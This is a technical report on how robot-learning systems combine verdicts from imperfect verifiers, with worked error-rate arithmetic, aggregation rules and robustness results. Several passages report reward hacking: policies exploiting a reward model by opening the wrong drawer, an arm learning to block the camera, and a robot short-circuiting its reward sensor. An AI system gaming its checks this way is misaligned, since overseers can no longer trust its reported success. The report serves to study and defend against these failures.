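# Combining imperfect verifiers in robot learning, and what happens when one of them is wrong

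## Robot verifiers, their errors and how their verdicts are combined

In robot learning, a verifier is anything that assesses a robot's behaviour or proposed action and returns a verdict or score. It can be a person who marks each attempt as a success or failure, a line of code that reads a joint sensor, or a neural network that compares camera images with the instruction. Robots need verifiers because physical tasks have no answer key. A test suite can check a sorting program in milliseconds, but a person or machine has to look at a drawer to tell whether a robot shut it, and the view may be bad.

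All verifiers make mistakes, so designers often combine the verdicts of several, hoping that the others will outvote whichever one is wrong. This works only under some conditions, and describing them requires terms for the verifiers' errors and for the ways of combining their verdicts.

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed roughly 150 verifiers for robot policies. (A policy is the program, nowadays usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into actions.) They write a verifier as a function:

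verifier: (context, candidate) → score

The context is what the robot observed plus the goal, which is often a written instruction. The candidate is the behaviour being judged, which can be anything from a short burst of motor commands to a complete attempt, or a whole policy. The score can be a yes or no, a number, several numbers or a probability distribution.

A threshold turns a score into a verdict. The reward model in *Robometer* (2026) is a network that scores attempts so that a policy can learn from them. It outputs a probability of success, and once that probability passes 0.6, the training program marks the attempt as a success and ends it. Changing the threshold would change which mistakes the model makes.

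### Who supplies the judgment

Wan and colleagues sort verifiers into four families by the source of the judgment:

- **Human verifiers** are people who mark attempts, compare two of them, or take over the controls when the robot is about to go wrong.
- **Rule-based and formal verifiers** apply a criterion that someone fixed before the run. It may be a simple test on the final position of an object, or a proof that the arm cannot enter a forbidden region.
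- **Learned and pretrained verifiers** are neural networks. Some learned the job from robot data. Others are general vision-language models (VLMs), which answer questions about images or video.
- **Model-intrinsic verifiers** read a quantity that the robot's own policy or predictive model already computes, such as how uncertain the policy is about its next action.

The survey compares the four families of verifiers on two properties. Availability covers how much a verdict costs, how early in an attempt it arrives and how often one can ask for it. Credibility is how much we can learn about the task from a high score. Credibility falls as availability rises, which gives the survey its title. A person's judgment comes closest to the intended meaning of "close the drawer", but people are slow and expensive. The policy's own uncertainty is available at every step and costs almost nothing. However,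 it measures how unsure the policy is, not whether the drawer is closed, so a failure that looks familiar to the policy can still score well.

This trade-off is a pattern in the literature, not a measured law, and rules don't fit it neatly. In a simulator, a rule can use exact positions with almost no extra work, so it seems both available and credible. On a real robot, the same rule needs a sensor or vision system to estimate those positions. Even perfect measurements don't help if the rule tests the wrong condition, which happens more often than one might expect.

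*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a related grouping but puts checks that a model writes itself in a separate category, because a model that writes both the robot's program and the check on it can misread the task in both, so the two can agree even though both are wrong. Agreement between verifiers is therefore reassuring only when they could have disagreed.

### One drawer, three verifiers

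Suppose a robot arm is instructed to "close the middle drawer", and three verifiers judge the result. A VLM judges from camera images whether the drawer is closed. A rule uses the position of the middle drawer's joint and accepts the result if the drawer is less than one centimetre open. A learned progress model takes the video as input and outputs a number from 0 to 1 for how far the task has advanced. This example is invented, but each of the mistakes below has a counterpart in published work.

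At the end of the attempt, the arm stands between the camera and the drawer and hides a three-centimetre gap, so the sensible answer from the VLM would be "cannot tell". *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) found that VLM judges lean towards "success" when the evidence is ambiguous, and that giving them more room to reason did not fix this. Near misses are also hard to judge when nothing blocks the view. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) reports that large general VLMs often mistook partly successful attempts at real-robot tasks for full successes. Wan and colleagues point to a case in *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) where a general model judged a failed attempt to open a drawer to be a success.

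The joint-position rule doesn't depend on the camera, but it can still be wrong. If the robot slams the drawer, the joint reading can dip below one centimetre, and the rule accepts just before the drawer bounces open again. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, call this a transient success. They audited the hand-written success rules of three simulated benchmarks, where an episode ends as soon as the rule accepts. One of those rules accepted a stack of blocks that was already toppling. Their repaired rules count a success only after the conditions have held for one second.

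Transient success was the rarest of the five causes they found. Some rules left out a condition that the instruction required. Others accepted too large a region, so a straw lying across the rim of a cup counted as inside it. Some rules checked a proxy instead of the physical state. One treated the command to open the gripper as proof that the robot had released a computer mouse, so it accepted the result while the gripper still held the mouse 21 centimetres above its stand. Other rules included extra requirements. A robot put a stapler on its mat as instructed, but the rule rejected the result because the stapler was five degrees off an angle that the instruction never mentioned.

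Whether a verdict counts as that last kind of error depends on how the task defines success. Li and colleagues note that an instruction usually doesn't specify how far a drawer must open. The same is true of closing. If one verifier accepts a one-centimetre gap and another doesn't, they are using different definitions of "closed". No voting rule can settle which definition is right, so someone has to choose one before anyone can count errors.

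Developers often train progress models on successful demonstrations, using elapsed time as the label, so a task is labeled half done halfway through the video. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, point out that these labels equate achievement with elapsed time. The model's score can therefore rise even if the gripper slips off a drawer and makes its usual motion in empty air. To test for this, they collected videos of real robots making the motions of a task without achieving its effect, such as wiping a table with an empty gripper.

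Combining these verifiers is attractive because they tend to make different mistakes. A blocked camera doesn't affect the joint reading, and a VLM that checks the scene a few seconds later would catch the bounce. But the VLM and the progress model both depend on the camera, so an arm in front of the lens can cause both to err. Liang and colleagues found that none of the 27 evaluators they tested could report that the decisive view was missing. When several verifiers make errors on the same cases more often than chance would predict, the errors are called correlated. Correlated errors are the main threat to any scheme that relies on correct verifiers outvoting wrong ones.

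### What one error costs

A verifier makes a false positive when it accepts a failure as a success, and a false negative when it rejects a success. Song and colleagues call these phantom successes and silent failures in the title of their audit. Wan and colleagues list four uses of a verdict, and the consequences of an error differ between them.

When a verifier selects training data, a false positive adds a failed attempt to the set that the policy imitates, while a false negative discards a good attempt that took robot time to collect. When it ranks policies, errors can put a worse policy first. When it supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, a false positive rewards a failure, and training makes that failure more frequent. When it acts as a runtime gate, deciding whether an action may go ahead, a false positive can allow an action that breaks the hardware, and a false negative stops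 a robot that was working properly. Navasardyan and colleagues also mention verdicts that trigger a retry. If the task is to close a drawer, a false positive leaves it open while the robot moves on, and a false negative sends the robot back to push a drawer that is already closed.

Wan and colleagues divide the uses of a verifier into two groups. In data selection and ranking, the verifier judges attempts that were produced without regard to it, so they argue that its errors average out. A verifier used as a reward or a gate is exposed to a search for inputs that it scores wrongly, and one rare blind spot can be enough to make it useless.

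Random verifier errors average out, but errors that affect one policy more than another do not. In the simulated task "click bell", Song and colleagues found that the original rule counted an attempt as successful even if the gripper stopped above the bell without touching it. With the repaired rule, the success rate of one policy, X-VLA, fell from 95% to 20%, while that of another, LingBot-VA, did not fall. The overall ranking of policies held because the benchmark averages over many tasks, but comparing these two policies on that task alone under the original rule would have been badly misleading.

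### J: does the signal still point the right way?

One number captures whether a verifier carries useful information. Count an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. On failures, the average verdict equals the false-positive rate, the share of failures that the verifier accepts. On successes, it equals 1 minus the false-negative rate, the share of successes that the verifier rejects. The gap between the two averages is

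J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect verifier has J = 1. If the joint-position rule accepts 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, J is 0.7. A verifier that accepts everything never rejects a success, but its false-positive rate is 1, so J is 0, the same as for a coin flip. If the joint sensor's sign were reversed, the rule would accept open drawers and reject closed ones, and J would drop below 0. Many robot studies instead report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so the best detector in *FailBench*, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, has a J of 0.54.

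A combined signal is corrective if its J is above 0, meaning that it still favours success over failure on average. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in the training of language models. For random errors, theory predicts slower learning when J is positive, no learning when J is 0 and collapse when J is negative, and experiments on code generation support this. False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. The algebra carries over to robots, but the size of the effects may not, since all of this evidence comes from text and code.

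J doesn't account for how common success is, and success is rare early in robot learning. If a policy closes the drawer in 10 of 100 attempts, the rule with J = 0.7 accepts 8 of the 10 successes and 9 of the 90 failures. So 9 of the 17 attempts that enter the training set as successes are actually failures, even though the verifier is quite good.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

J also averages over all failures, even though they differ. Gupta and Joshi distinguish errors by their structure. An error is random when it depends only on whether the attempt succeeded, as when electrical noise occasionally flips the joint reading. An error is systematic when it depends on some other property of the attempt or the scene. An exploitable error is a systematic false positive whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it.

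Afternoon glare that makes a half-open drawer look shut causes a systematic error, but the robot cannot produce the glare. It can, however, block the camera with its arm, and if hiding the drawer earns a reward, training can teach it to do so. Systematic false negatives also shape behaviour, because a policy can learn to avoid them. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model that began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English.

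*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using the Robometer model as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the arm opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. In a control that used the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

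The usual check on a reward model would not have caught this, because Robometer separated successes from failures well overall. In most failures, the robot barely moved anything, and these attempts scored low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored much higher, so training replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. On a related set of drawer attempts, Luo and colleagues applied Robometer's 0.6 threshold, which accepted 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-drawer failures. For wrong-drawer failures alone, J is 0.73 − 0.89 = −0.16, so a signal that is corrective overall can still favor the kind of failure that the policy is moving toward.

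### Rules for combining verdicts

An aggregation rule turns several verdicts or scores into one. Suppose a robot that should close the middle drawer closes the top one instead. The VLM gives 0.7, the progress model gives 0.9, and the joint-position rule, which reads the middle drawer, gives 0. Each verifier, and the combination, accepts at 0.5 or above. With these made-up scores, whether the combination accepts depends on the aggregation rule.

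| Rule | How it works | Verdict on the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if any accepts | One acceptance is enough | Accept |
| Accept only if all accept | One rejection is a veto | Reject |
| Majority vote | More than half must accept | Accept, by two to one |
| Mean | Average the scores | 0.53, accept |
| Median | Take the middle score | 0.7, accept |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 0, reject |
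| Weighted sum | Multiply each score by a weight and add | 0.4 with weights 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, reject |

Several of these rules are equivalent when all verifiers share a threshold. The minimum score passes exactly when all verifiers accept, and the median of an odd number of scores passes exactly when a majority accept. The mean differs from both because it uses the size of each score, so one extreme score can move it across the threshold.

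The vetoes gave the right answer here because the joint-position rule was right. If its sensor stuck at "open", the same vetoes would reject every success, so vetoes are not always best. Compared with using any one verifier alone, requiring every verifier to accept can only remove false positives and add false negatives. Accepting when any verifier accepts has the opposite effect.

Averaging scores also assumes that they measure the same thing. Liang and colleagues stress that models called "reward" models measure different things. A progress score of 0.5 may mean that the drawer is half closed, while a success probability of 0.5 means that the judge rates the drawer as equally likely to be closed or not. The mean of these two scores has no clear meaning, and a threshold on it is a guess until someone checks it against known outcomes.

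Robot systems already combine signals in these ways, though often the signals aren't separate verifiers. *TOPReward* (2026) merges scores from several prompts into one success score, but they all come from one model given one video. In *Robometer*, the policy's reward at each step is −1, or 0 once the task counts as a success, plus a predicted progress between 0 and 1. When no person labels the outcomes, both terms come from the reward model. If it mistakes the top drawer for the middle one, both terms can rise together, and adding them doesn't correct the error.

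A failure alarm is also a verifier. It monitors a run in progress and rejects the run when it fires. Stopping the robot when any alarm fires is therefore the same as letting it continue only when all verifiers accept. In this report, a false alarm, which stops a run that would have succeeded, is a false negative, and a missed failure is a false positive. Papers on alarms often use these terms the other way round, with "positive" meaning that a failure was detected.

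The equivalence also explains why false alarms accumulate, since a run passes only if every alarm accepts at every check. Three alarms that each misfire on 1% of checks, independently, would stop about 78% of good runs over 50 checks. Consecutive camera frames resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but designers still have to set thresholds for whole runs rather than single checks. Wan and colleagues describe one monitor, SAFE, that does this. Its calibration bounds the chance of flagging a successful run, provided that later runs resemble the ones used for calibration. The bound covers only one alarm, so if three alarms each wrongly flag up to 5% of successful runs, stopping on any of them can halt up to 15%.

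## Theory: when a combined verdict survives one wrong verifier

Whether the other verifiers can outvote a wrong one depends on how it is wrong, how accurate the others are, and the aggregation rule. If the verifiers err independently, simple arithmetic gives exact answers.

Verifiers are independent here if, once we know whether an attempt succeeded, learning that one verifier made a mistake doesn't change the probability that another did. Good verifiers can meet this condition and still agree most of the time, because they respond to the same outcome. Real panels often aren't independent in this sense. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine language models judging text carried about as much information as two independent judges. The figures below are therefore probably optimistic for real panels.

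### Three verifiers, one of them broken

Suppose three verifiers judge whether a robot closed a drawer, and each errs independently with false-positive and false-negative rates of 20%. Each alone has J = 0.6. A majority vote is wrong when at least two of them are wrong. The chance that exactly two err is 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.096, and the chance that all three err is 0.2³ = 0.008. The majority vote therefore has false-positive and false-negative rates of 10.4%, and J rises to 0.79.

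Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, gives the general formula. If a panel of n verifiers accepts whenever at least k of them accept, and each accepts with probability a, then

P(panel accepts) = Σ C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i verifiers out of n. For failed attempts, a is the false-positive rate of a single verifier. For successes, it is 1 minus the false-negative rate. "Any accepts" is the case k = 1 and "all accept" is the case k = n. With our three verifiers, "any accepts" has 48.8% false positives and 0.8% false negatives, and "all accept" has the reverse. Both have a J of about 0.50, which is worse than using one verifier by itself.

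If one of the three verifiers breaks, it could get stuck on "accept", like a VLM that answers yes to everything, or on "reject", like a jammed joint sensor that always reads "open". In the worst case, it accepts every failure and rejects every success. The table shows J for the whole panel.

| Third verifier | Majority | Any accepts | All accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
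| Stuck on "accept" | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Stuck on "reject" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 0.28 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

When one verifier is stuck on "accept", the majority rule needs only one more acceptance. It accepts a failure unless both working verifiers reject it, which gives 1 − 0.8² = 36% false positives, and it rejects a success only if both working verifiers err, which gives 4% false negatives. The "all accept" rule depends only on the two working verifiers and has 4% false positives and 36% false negatives. The "any accepts" rule accepts everything.

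The majority and "all accept" have the same J in that row, but they make different errors. If 10 of 100 attempts succeed, the majority accepts about 10 successes and 32 failures, while "all accept" accepts about 6 successes and 4 failures. Anyone collecting demonstrations for a robot to imitate would much prefer the second set, even though it is smaller.

A majority vote of three verifiers with one stuck has J = 0.6, the same as one working verifier alone. Five verifiers with one stuck have J = 0.79, the same as three working ones. In effect, the stuck verifier cancels a working one, and this also holds for larger odd panels as long as the working verifiers make both kinds of error at equal rates.

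An always-wrong verifier does more damage, because the other two must both be right to outvote it. If each of them is right with probability p on successes and on failures alike, the majority is right with probability p², so both of its error rates are 1 − p² and

J = 1 − 2(1 − p²) = 2p² − 1

This is positive only if p is greater than 1/√2, or about 0.71. At p = 0.8 the majority is right 64% of the time. At p = 0.7 it is right only 49% of the time, even though two of the three verifiers are decent. If the two working verifiers have different accuracies, the product of those accuracies must exceed one half, so 90% and 60% are just enough. The panel can therefore stay corrective with one wrong member, but it is always less accurate than a working verifier alone, because p² is smaller than p for any imperfect verifier.

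Assuming that a verifier is wrong every time is harsh, since it would have to track the outcome perfectly. A joint sensor with its sign reversed is a more realistic case. If the sensor used to be right 80% of the time, it is now right 20% of the time, because the reversal turns its old errors into correct verdicts. The majority is then right 70.4% of the time, with J = 0.41. With this kind of inversion, a majority of three stays corrective whenever the working verifiers are better than chance.

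Reinforcement learning can produce a verifier error that is harder to spot. The policy may find a type of failure that one verifier always accepts, as in the wrong-drawer failures that Luo and colleagues studied, while that verifier still judges successes normally. The majority then accepts 36% of those failures and rejects 10.4% of successes, so J for that type of failure is 0.54 and the combined verdict survives the error. If the policy then finds a failure that two of the three verifiers always accept, the majority always accepts it too, J drops to −0.10, and the combined verdict no longer survives.

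Gupta and Joshi show that when errors are random, the strength of the training signal is also proportional to J in methods that compare each attempt's reward with its group's average. By this account, a majority vote keeps 79% of the signal when all its verifiers work and 28% when one is always wrong. But a positive J does not guarantee that training works. In one language-model experiment in their review, a model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

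### What more verifiers buy

The classic argument for large panels is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It assumes that a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). If p is below one half, larger groups do worse, and a single voter is best.

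With verifiers that are right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, a majority of five 94.2% and a majority of seven 96.7%. Now make one of the five always wrong. At least three of the other four have to be right, which happens with probability

4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴ = 0.82

With five verifiers, one of them always wrong, J is 0.64, which corresponds to 82% accuracy. That is barely better than a single working verifier, but a real improvement on three verifiers with the same fault, which are 64% accurate. The panel stays corrective if each of the four working verifiers is right more than about 61% of the time, compared with 71% when there are only two. If a second verifier is always wrong, the majority is right only 51% of the time, because all three remaining verifiers have to be right.

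In a very large panel, whether the majority is right depends on the average accuracy of the members. If a share β of them is always wrong and the rest are right with probability p, the majority is right when (1 − β) × p is above one half. For p = 0.8, this holds as long as fewer than 37.5% of the members are always wrong.

Papers on sensor networks often give a limit of one half instead. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* reports an earlier result that detection errors can still shrink exponentially if and only if attackers control fewer than half of the sensors. The two limits differ because they apply to different faults. An attacked sensor that takes readings as accurate as the others' but reports the opposite is right 20% of the time instead of never, so the average accuracy stays above one half until attacked sensors make up half of the network.

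Condorcet's theorem also assumes that one number describes each voter's accuracy. A robot verifier has two error rates, so it must be right more than half the time on failures and on successes separately. Take a lenient judge that accepts 60% of failures and rejects only 5% of successes. Its J is 0.35, so it carries useful information. But it is right on only 40% of failures, so adding more such judges makes the majority less accurate on failures. A majority of five accepts 68% of failures, and J falls to 0.32. As the panel grows further, the majority comes to accept nearly every failure.

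This is plausible for VLM judges, since Navasardyan and colleagues found that they lean towards "success". The remedy is to require more acceptances to offset that leniency. If all five lenient judges have to accept, false positives fall to 8%, false negatives rise to 23%, and J is 0.70. In this example, adding judges helped only with the stricter threshold.

### Scores without limits

A broken verifier that returns yes or no can only cast one wrong vote, but one that returns a number can do more damage. Suppose two working verifiers score a success at 0.8 and 0.7 and a failure at 0.3 and 0.2, while a faulty one scores the success at 0 and the failure at 10. A good aggregation rule should still score the success higher than the failure.

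| Rule | Success | Failure | Ranks them correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.7 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Mean | 0.5 | 3.5 | No |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.2 | No |
| Maximum | 0.8 | 10 | No |

Clipping every score to the range from 0 to 1 helps, but a faulty verifier can still make the mean rank the attempts incorrectly. If it scores the success at 0 and the failure at 1, the mean ranks them correctly only if the working verifiers' gaps between success and failure add up to more than 1. In this example, the failure's clipped scores are 0.3, 0.2 and 1, and the working verifiers' gaps are 0.5 each, so the two attempts tie with a mean of 0.5.

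Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by a rule's breakdown point, the smallest share of inputs that someone would have to corrupt to push the result arbitrarily far. A verdict reached by vote cannot move arbitrarily far, so the closest equivalent is the smallest number of verifiers that can dictate the verdict whatever the others do. The counts below follow from these definitions, for a panel with an odd number n of verifiers.

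| Rule | Corrupt verifiers needed to force a high score or "accept" | Needed to force a low score or "reject" | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, or weighted sum without zero weights | 1 | 1 | 1/n |
| Median | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 | Just over 1/2 |
| Minimum | n | 1 | 1/n |
| Maximum | 1 | n | 1/n |
| Majority vote | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 | Just over 1/2 |
| All accept | n | 1 | 1/n |
| Any accepts | 1 | n | 1/n |

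The breakdown point reflects only the worse of the two directions of error, so it understates how well the minimum resists false positives. A single faulty verifier can lower the minimum and make the robot discard good attempts, but it cannot raise the minimum above the lowest score from the other verifiers. This may be acceptable if false positives are the main worry, though in the example above a faulty 0 on the success was enough to reverse the ranking.

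A high breakdown point is also a limited guarantee. One verifier cannot outvote the other two in a majority vote of three, but an always-wrong verifier still cut J from 0.79 to 0.28.

With one faulty verifier out of three, the median always lies between the two working verifiers' scores or equals one of them. This protects the ranking when both working verifiers score the success higher than either scores the failure, but it may not when they use different scales. Suppose one working verifier gives the success 0.9 and the failure 0.6, and a stricter one gives them 0.4 and 0.1. Both rank the attempts correctly, but if the faulty verifier gives the success 0 and the failure 1, the medians are 0.4 and 0.6, and the failure ranks higher. As with the mean, designers have to put the scores on a common scale before they can rely on the median.

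### Weighting verifiers by reliability

All of these rules give every verifier equal weight. If one verifier is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 79% of the time, which is worse than using the best verifier alone. A weighted vote avoids this, and under certain conditions the best weights are known.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, analyse a rule that Nitzan and Paroush proved optimal in 1982. Count an acceptance as +1 and a rejection as −1, multiply each by a weight, and accept if the sum is positive. The optimal weight for a verifier that is right with probability p is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

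w = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The proof assumes that the verifiers err independently, that successes and failures are equally common, and that we know each p. (Estimating p from data is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

| Accuracy p | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1.39 |

A verifier with 90% accuracy has the same log-odds weight as two verifiers with 75% accuracy, because odds of 9 to 1 are the square of 3 to 1. Two verifiers with 60% accuracy have a combined weight of 0.81, compared with 2.20 for one with 90% accuracy, so they can never outvote it, and the optimal rule follows the 90% verifier.

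A verifier with 50% accuracy gets no weight, and one below 50% gets a negative weight, so its acceptance counts as evidence of failure. Kallas likewise notes that reversing the decisions of detectors that do worse than chance makes them useful again. Under these assumptions, an always-wrong verifier would have a weight of minus infinity, since reversing its verdicts makes it perfect. If we know which verifier is always wrong, the panel can therefore be right every time, while a majority vote over the same verdicts has J = 0.28 because it doesn't use that knowledge.

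Berend and Kontorovich also bound the error of the optimal rule. They add up (p − ½) × w over the panel and call the total Φ. The chance of a wrong verdict is at most e^(−Φ/2), and it is small only if Φ is large. A verifier at 50% adds nothing to Φ, and one at 20% adds as much as one at 80%. The bound is loose for small panels. For three verifiers at 80%, the bound is 54%, but the actual error is 10.4%. For twenty such verifiers, the bound is below 2%.

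For verifiers with unequal error rates, Kallas derives a more general version called the Chair–Varshney rule. In this report's terms, each acceptance adds ln((1 − FN)/FP) to a total and each rejection adds ln(FN/(1 − FP)), where FP and FN are the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates. The panel accepts if the total exceeds a threshold. For the lenient judge, which accepts 60% of failures and rejects 5% of successes, an acceptance adds 0.46 and a rejection subtracts 2.08. A single rejection therefore outweighs four acceptances, which is why the panel of five did much better when it required all five to accept.

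*Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) rearranges the rule so that each verifier has a single weight, which enters the total only when that verifier accepts:

w = ln( (1 − FN)(1 − FP) / (FN × FP) )

The top of this fraction minus the bottom equals 1 − FN − FP, which is J, so the weight has the same sign as J and is zero when J is zero. J therefore determines both whether a verifier's reward favors successes over failures and whether its vote should be counted as given, reversed or ignored. A verifier stuck on "accept" gets no weight because, as Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, a verdict that is equally likely on successes and failures provides no evidence.

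Removing a stuck verifier from a panel of three does not raise J, however. Two equally good verifiers remain, and J is 0.6 whether the panel requires one acceptance or two. Removal does let the designer choose which error to favour. If the stuck verifier stays in the majority vote, the favoured error depends on whether it is stuck on accept or reject.

The threshold depends on how common successes are and what each error costs. If correct verdicts cost nothing, it is the logarithm of

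(share of failures × cost of a false positive) / (share of successes × cost of a false negative)

If 10% of attempts succeed and false positives and false negatives are weighted equally, the threshold is ln 9 = 2.20. The joint-position rule from the first section has 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, so its acceptance contributes ln 8 = 2.08, just below the threshold. This agrees with the earlier count, in which 9 of the 17 accepted attempts were failures. Two independent verifiers of that quality contribute 4.16 if both accept. That would exceed the threshold even if false positives were weighted five times as heavily as false negatives, which would raise the threshold to 3.81.

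Abdelkader and colleagues stress that the rule is optimal only for the verdicts it receives. If each verifier reduces a detailed score to a yes or no, it discards information that no weighting of the verdicts can recover.

The weights also remove some of a majority vote's protection against one wrong verifier. In the panel with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the best verifier outweighs the other two combined. If its camera slips after the designer has set the weights, the other two cannot outvote it.

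### When a reward has nothing to check it against

The results so far assume that the error rates are known, or at least that most verifiers are known to be sound. A robot that learns from a single reward signal has neither advantage. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study this case mathematically in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward.

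Their model is a standard reinforcement learning problem in which every state has a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function turns the true reward into the reward the robot observes, and it may do so differently in each state. In the shower, it turns any true reward into 1. The robot should maximise the true reward but sees only the observed one.

Without further assumptions, a robot cannot work out which rewards are false from a single corrupted signal, however much experience it has. For every possible world, we can construct another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The robot behaves the same way in both worlds, even though whatever is good in one is bad in the other. For example, it cannot tell whether the shower reward is false or the shower is really good and the reward for baking cakes is false.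 Everitt and colleagues use this construction to show that, in the worst case, any policy falls short of the best possible one by at least half as much as the worst policy does.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" shows that a robot can still fail if it treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, instead of maximising it. This can happen even if only a few states are corrupt and high true rewards are common, because the robot cannot find out which states are corrupt. The paper also reports a small simulation on a grid with one good tile worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. After a million steps, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, had an average observed reward of 0.92 and an average true reward below 0.01.

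The underlying problem is that each state is what the paper calls self-observing, meaning the robot learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the shower breaks the sensor, every reading about the shower comes from a broken sensor, so collecting more readings there does not help.

Getting information about a state from somewhere else does help. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. The paper's smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the readings the robot takes there. Suppose the robot sees a reward of 0 for state A while in A, and a reward of 1 for state B while in B. Either reading could be false, but not both, so three possibilities remain. Now suppose it receives the same report in both states, "A is worth 0 and B is worth 1". The report must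 be true, because it could be false only if both states were corrupt.

The general result gives two ways to make every true reward learnable in a finite expected time. Suppose that at most q of the places from which the robot gets its information are corrupt. For each state, it is enough to have either

- one observer that is known to be safe, such as a careful human evaluation back in the lab, or
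- more than 2q observers, whose majority the robot can follow.

If at most q of 2q + 1 observers are corrupt, at least q + 1 are sound, so the sound observers outnumber the corrupt ones. Tolerating one corrupt observer therefore requires three in total, and tolerating two requires five.

The panel at the start of this section also had three verifiers, but an always-wrong verifier left J at only 0.28. The results differ because Everitt and colleagues assume that every sound observer reports the exact true reward, so p = 1 in the formula 2p² − 1 and J = 1. If sound observers are right 80% of the time, those in a group of 2q + 1 still outnumber the q corrupt ones but no longer guarantee the right answer.

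The number q also has to count every corrupted observer, even when several share one cause. If one dirty lens spoils the input to both a VLM and a progress model, q is 2 and the robot needs five observers. The proof assumes that the corruption stays fixed. The paper leaves open the case where the robot's own actions can change it, as when an arm learns to block a camera.

Some extra sources of feedback do not meet the condition. Watching a person act mostly reveals the value of states that the person could soon reach, so there may be too few viewpoints on any one state. Everitt and colleagues construct a case where a robot misreads the person's actions in one state and stays there permanently. They recommend combining several kinds of feedback, which makes it easier to get enough viewpoints on every state.

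If no cross-check is available, one option is for the robot to choose at random among all states with a high observed reward, instead of choosing the one with the highest. This works when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. In a test on a grid with four good tiles, this method raised the average true reward from about 0.01 to between 0.67 and 0.77, though results varied a lot between runs. With only one good tile, the average reached 0.38 at best.

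### Combining ranges instead of points

Two working sensors measuring the same physical quantity, such as the width of a drawer's gap, will almost never return the same number, so a majority vote over raw readings makes no sense. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) solves this by having each sensor report an interval that should contain the true value.

The method assumes that at most f of the n sensors are wrong. If so, the true value lies in at least n − f of the intervals. The method returns the range from the smallest to the largest point that lies in at least n − f intervals.

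Suppose three sensors measure the gap in centimetres, and at most one is wrong. They report 0.2 to 0.8, 0.5 to 1.1, and 2.8 to 3.4. Only the range from 0.5 to 0.8 lies in two of the intervals, so that is the result. The third interval doesn't overlap with it, which proves the third sensor is wrong, and the system can flag that sensor for repair. Averaging the midpoints would have given about 1.5 centimetres, which is outside all three intervals.

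The outcome is not always this clear. Suppose the sensors report 0.2 to 0.8, 0.7 to 1.3, and 1.2 to 1.8 centimetres. The first and third intervals don't overlap, so one of those sensors must be wrong, but the middle interval overlaps both, so the readings don't show which. The algorithm returns 0.7 to 1.3, so a rule that counts the drawer as closed below one centimetre gives no definite answer.

In such cases, Marzullo advises rewriting the rule to account for the uncertainty. The new rule can require that every point in the range meets the condition, or that at least one does. For a pressure vessel, he would open the relief valve if any point in the range is above the limit, because an unnecessary opening is better than an explosion. For the drawer, accepting only if the whole range is below one centimetre avoids false positives but causes more false negatives.

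How many sensors this takes depends on how they can fail:

- If a failed sensor always reveals that it has failed, one working sensor is enough.
- If a failed sensor can report any wrong interval, but the system can detect intervals that are too wide, tolerating f failures takes 2f + 1 sensors. This matches an ordinary majority vote, and the two methods give the same result when the intervals shrink to points.
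- If a failed sensor can also report an interval that is too wide without anyone noticing, it takes more than 3f sensors to guarantee a result no wider than some correct sensor's interval. Tolerating one failure then takes four.

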